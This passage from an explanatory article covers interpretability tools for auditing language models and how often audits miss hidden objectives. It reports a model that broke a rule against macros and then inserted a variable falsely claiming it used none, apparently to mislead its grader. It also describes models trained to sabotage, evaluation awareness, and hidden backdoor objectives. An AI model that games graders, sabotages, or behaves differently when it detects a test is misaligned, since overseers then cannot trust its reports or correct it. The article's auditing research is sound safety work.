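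The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The two copies could learn to use "rabbit" to mean something else with each other, much as two sets of directions can rebuild the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its parts or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly.

Invented details are a more serious problem. For a prompt containing one line of a poem about a carrot, the NLA's output wrongly included the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. False claims about the text remained common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but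 they have no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

NLAs still did better than SAEs at finding the hidden objective in the Haiku model. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the NLA's output described this as a known bias of reward models.

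That comparison favoured the NLA in two ways. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, while the SAE trained only on general text. Auditors of a real model could also start the verbaliser as a copy, but its text may then come from what it learned in training instead of from the activation. They could check by giving the verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku and seeing whether it still mentioned reward-model bias. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

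The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

In a broader test, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from language models and asked agents to predict how edits to the prompt would change it. Tools that read activations gave the agents no advantage over reading the transcript.

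### Checks before release

Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. During training, for example, Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them, then added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA described this as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one.

The audits also looked for signs that a model recognises a test, since it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They counted 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding, 26% on a standard programming benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The model did not mention being tested in any of the destructive-coding responses.

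There is no direct way to confirm what the model represented, so they tested whether the rate changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests, and fell when they steered it the other way. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates on all 11 evaluations. This is fairly good evidence that the measure tracks something real, though the percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. They accept that a linear probe might work as well.

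Dictionaries had a different role in these investigations. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers then estimated how much individual latents contributed to the model's output. A latent for "ends in 91", from before the calculator ran, contributed more than one for "ends in 92". Here the hypothesis came from the NLA and the dictionary helped to test it, which is almost the reverse of the use that Peng and colleagues recommend.

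### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, takes its directions from the model's own vocabulary. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect the model's final layer, now and at later tokens, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h]

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per vocabulary token. The direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to say "soccer", averaged over many contexts. The J-space contains every activation that is a positively weighted sum of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. In the common form A ≈ ZD, the vocabulary and the model's weights determine D, so D isn't chosen for how well it reconstructs activations.

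The J-space reconstructs activations very poorly. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so its FVU is at least 0.9, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the NLAs. A typical vector for a single concept has only 6–7% of its variance in the J-space.

The evidence for identification is much stronger. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the chosen item's concept vector for another item's. When they swapped only the parts in the J-space, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% of the vector, adjusted to the same size, did so in only 5%. Here too, variance is a poor guide to importance, at least for what the model can report.

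The evidence of this kind is weaker for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and converted both versions back into activations. Steering Opus 4.6 along the difference changed the rhyme in its poem about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, which is closer to a substitution test, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5.

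Researchers have tested the J-space by removing it rather than substituting it for the full activation. Anthropic reports that a model with its J-space suppressed still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Much of what a model does therefore takes place outside the J-space, and replacing the activation with the J-space alone would probably damage the model severely.

Neither readout is complete. The basic J-space method covers only concepts that a single token can name. An NLA's description can run to about 500 tokens, but it may leave out information that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but a model can't describe.

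The J-space can also miss a concept that the model is using. In one experiment, the model supplied an adjective where a passage required one, but "adjective" was not among the leading words in the J-space anywhere in the passage. When the researchers asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" was among the leading words at three positions in the same text.

### Finding something and finding nothing

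If a latent is active on an ordinary input, and suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in the way we would predict from its label, we have good evidence that the model represents something relevant to that behaviour. Both conditions matter. Steering the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction made it misbehave, which shows only that the direction can cause misbehaviour. The evidence is better for the misaligned versions, because the latent had become more active in them and subtracting it reduced the misbehaviour.

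Even then, finding a concept doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem. In the calculator case, the NLA's output mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

Finding nothing is much harder to interpret, because it depends on how often the method would have found a problem that was there. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit detects it 13% of the time, about the rate for the NLA agents. Suppose also that 1% of audits of harmless models raise a false alarm. After an alarm, the probability of a hidden objective is

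0.1 × 0.13 / (0.1 × 0.13 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 59%

After an audit that finds nothing, the probability is

0.1 × 0.87 / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 8.9%

The alarm raises the probability nearly sixfold, while the clean result barely lowers it. If the audit detected 90% of hidden objectives, a clean result would lower the probability to 1.1%. A clean result can therefore be informative, but only when auditors have shown that the method rarely misses hidden objectives.

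Repeating the audit can help. Twenty independent runs with a 13% success rate would have a 94% chance of finding the objective at least once, but also an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm about a harmless model. Repetition doesn't help if the method can't detect the problem at all, for example because the dictionary has no latent for it or the NLA is applied to the wrong layer.

Reading only part of a response has a similar effect. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the NLA found signs of test awareness less often than the model stated that awareness openly. The responses were thousands of tokens long. If the signs appeared at 20 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them 82% of the time.

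Auditors can estimate their miss rate by planting problems, as in the two audits above. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's full audit process this way. A person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The researchers hadn't trained these models to hide their sabotage, so the rate could be lower for a model that hides it.
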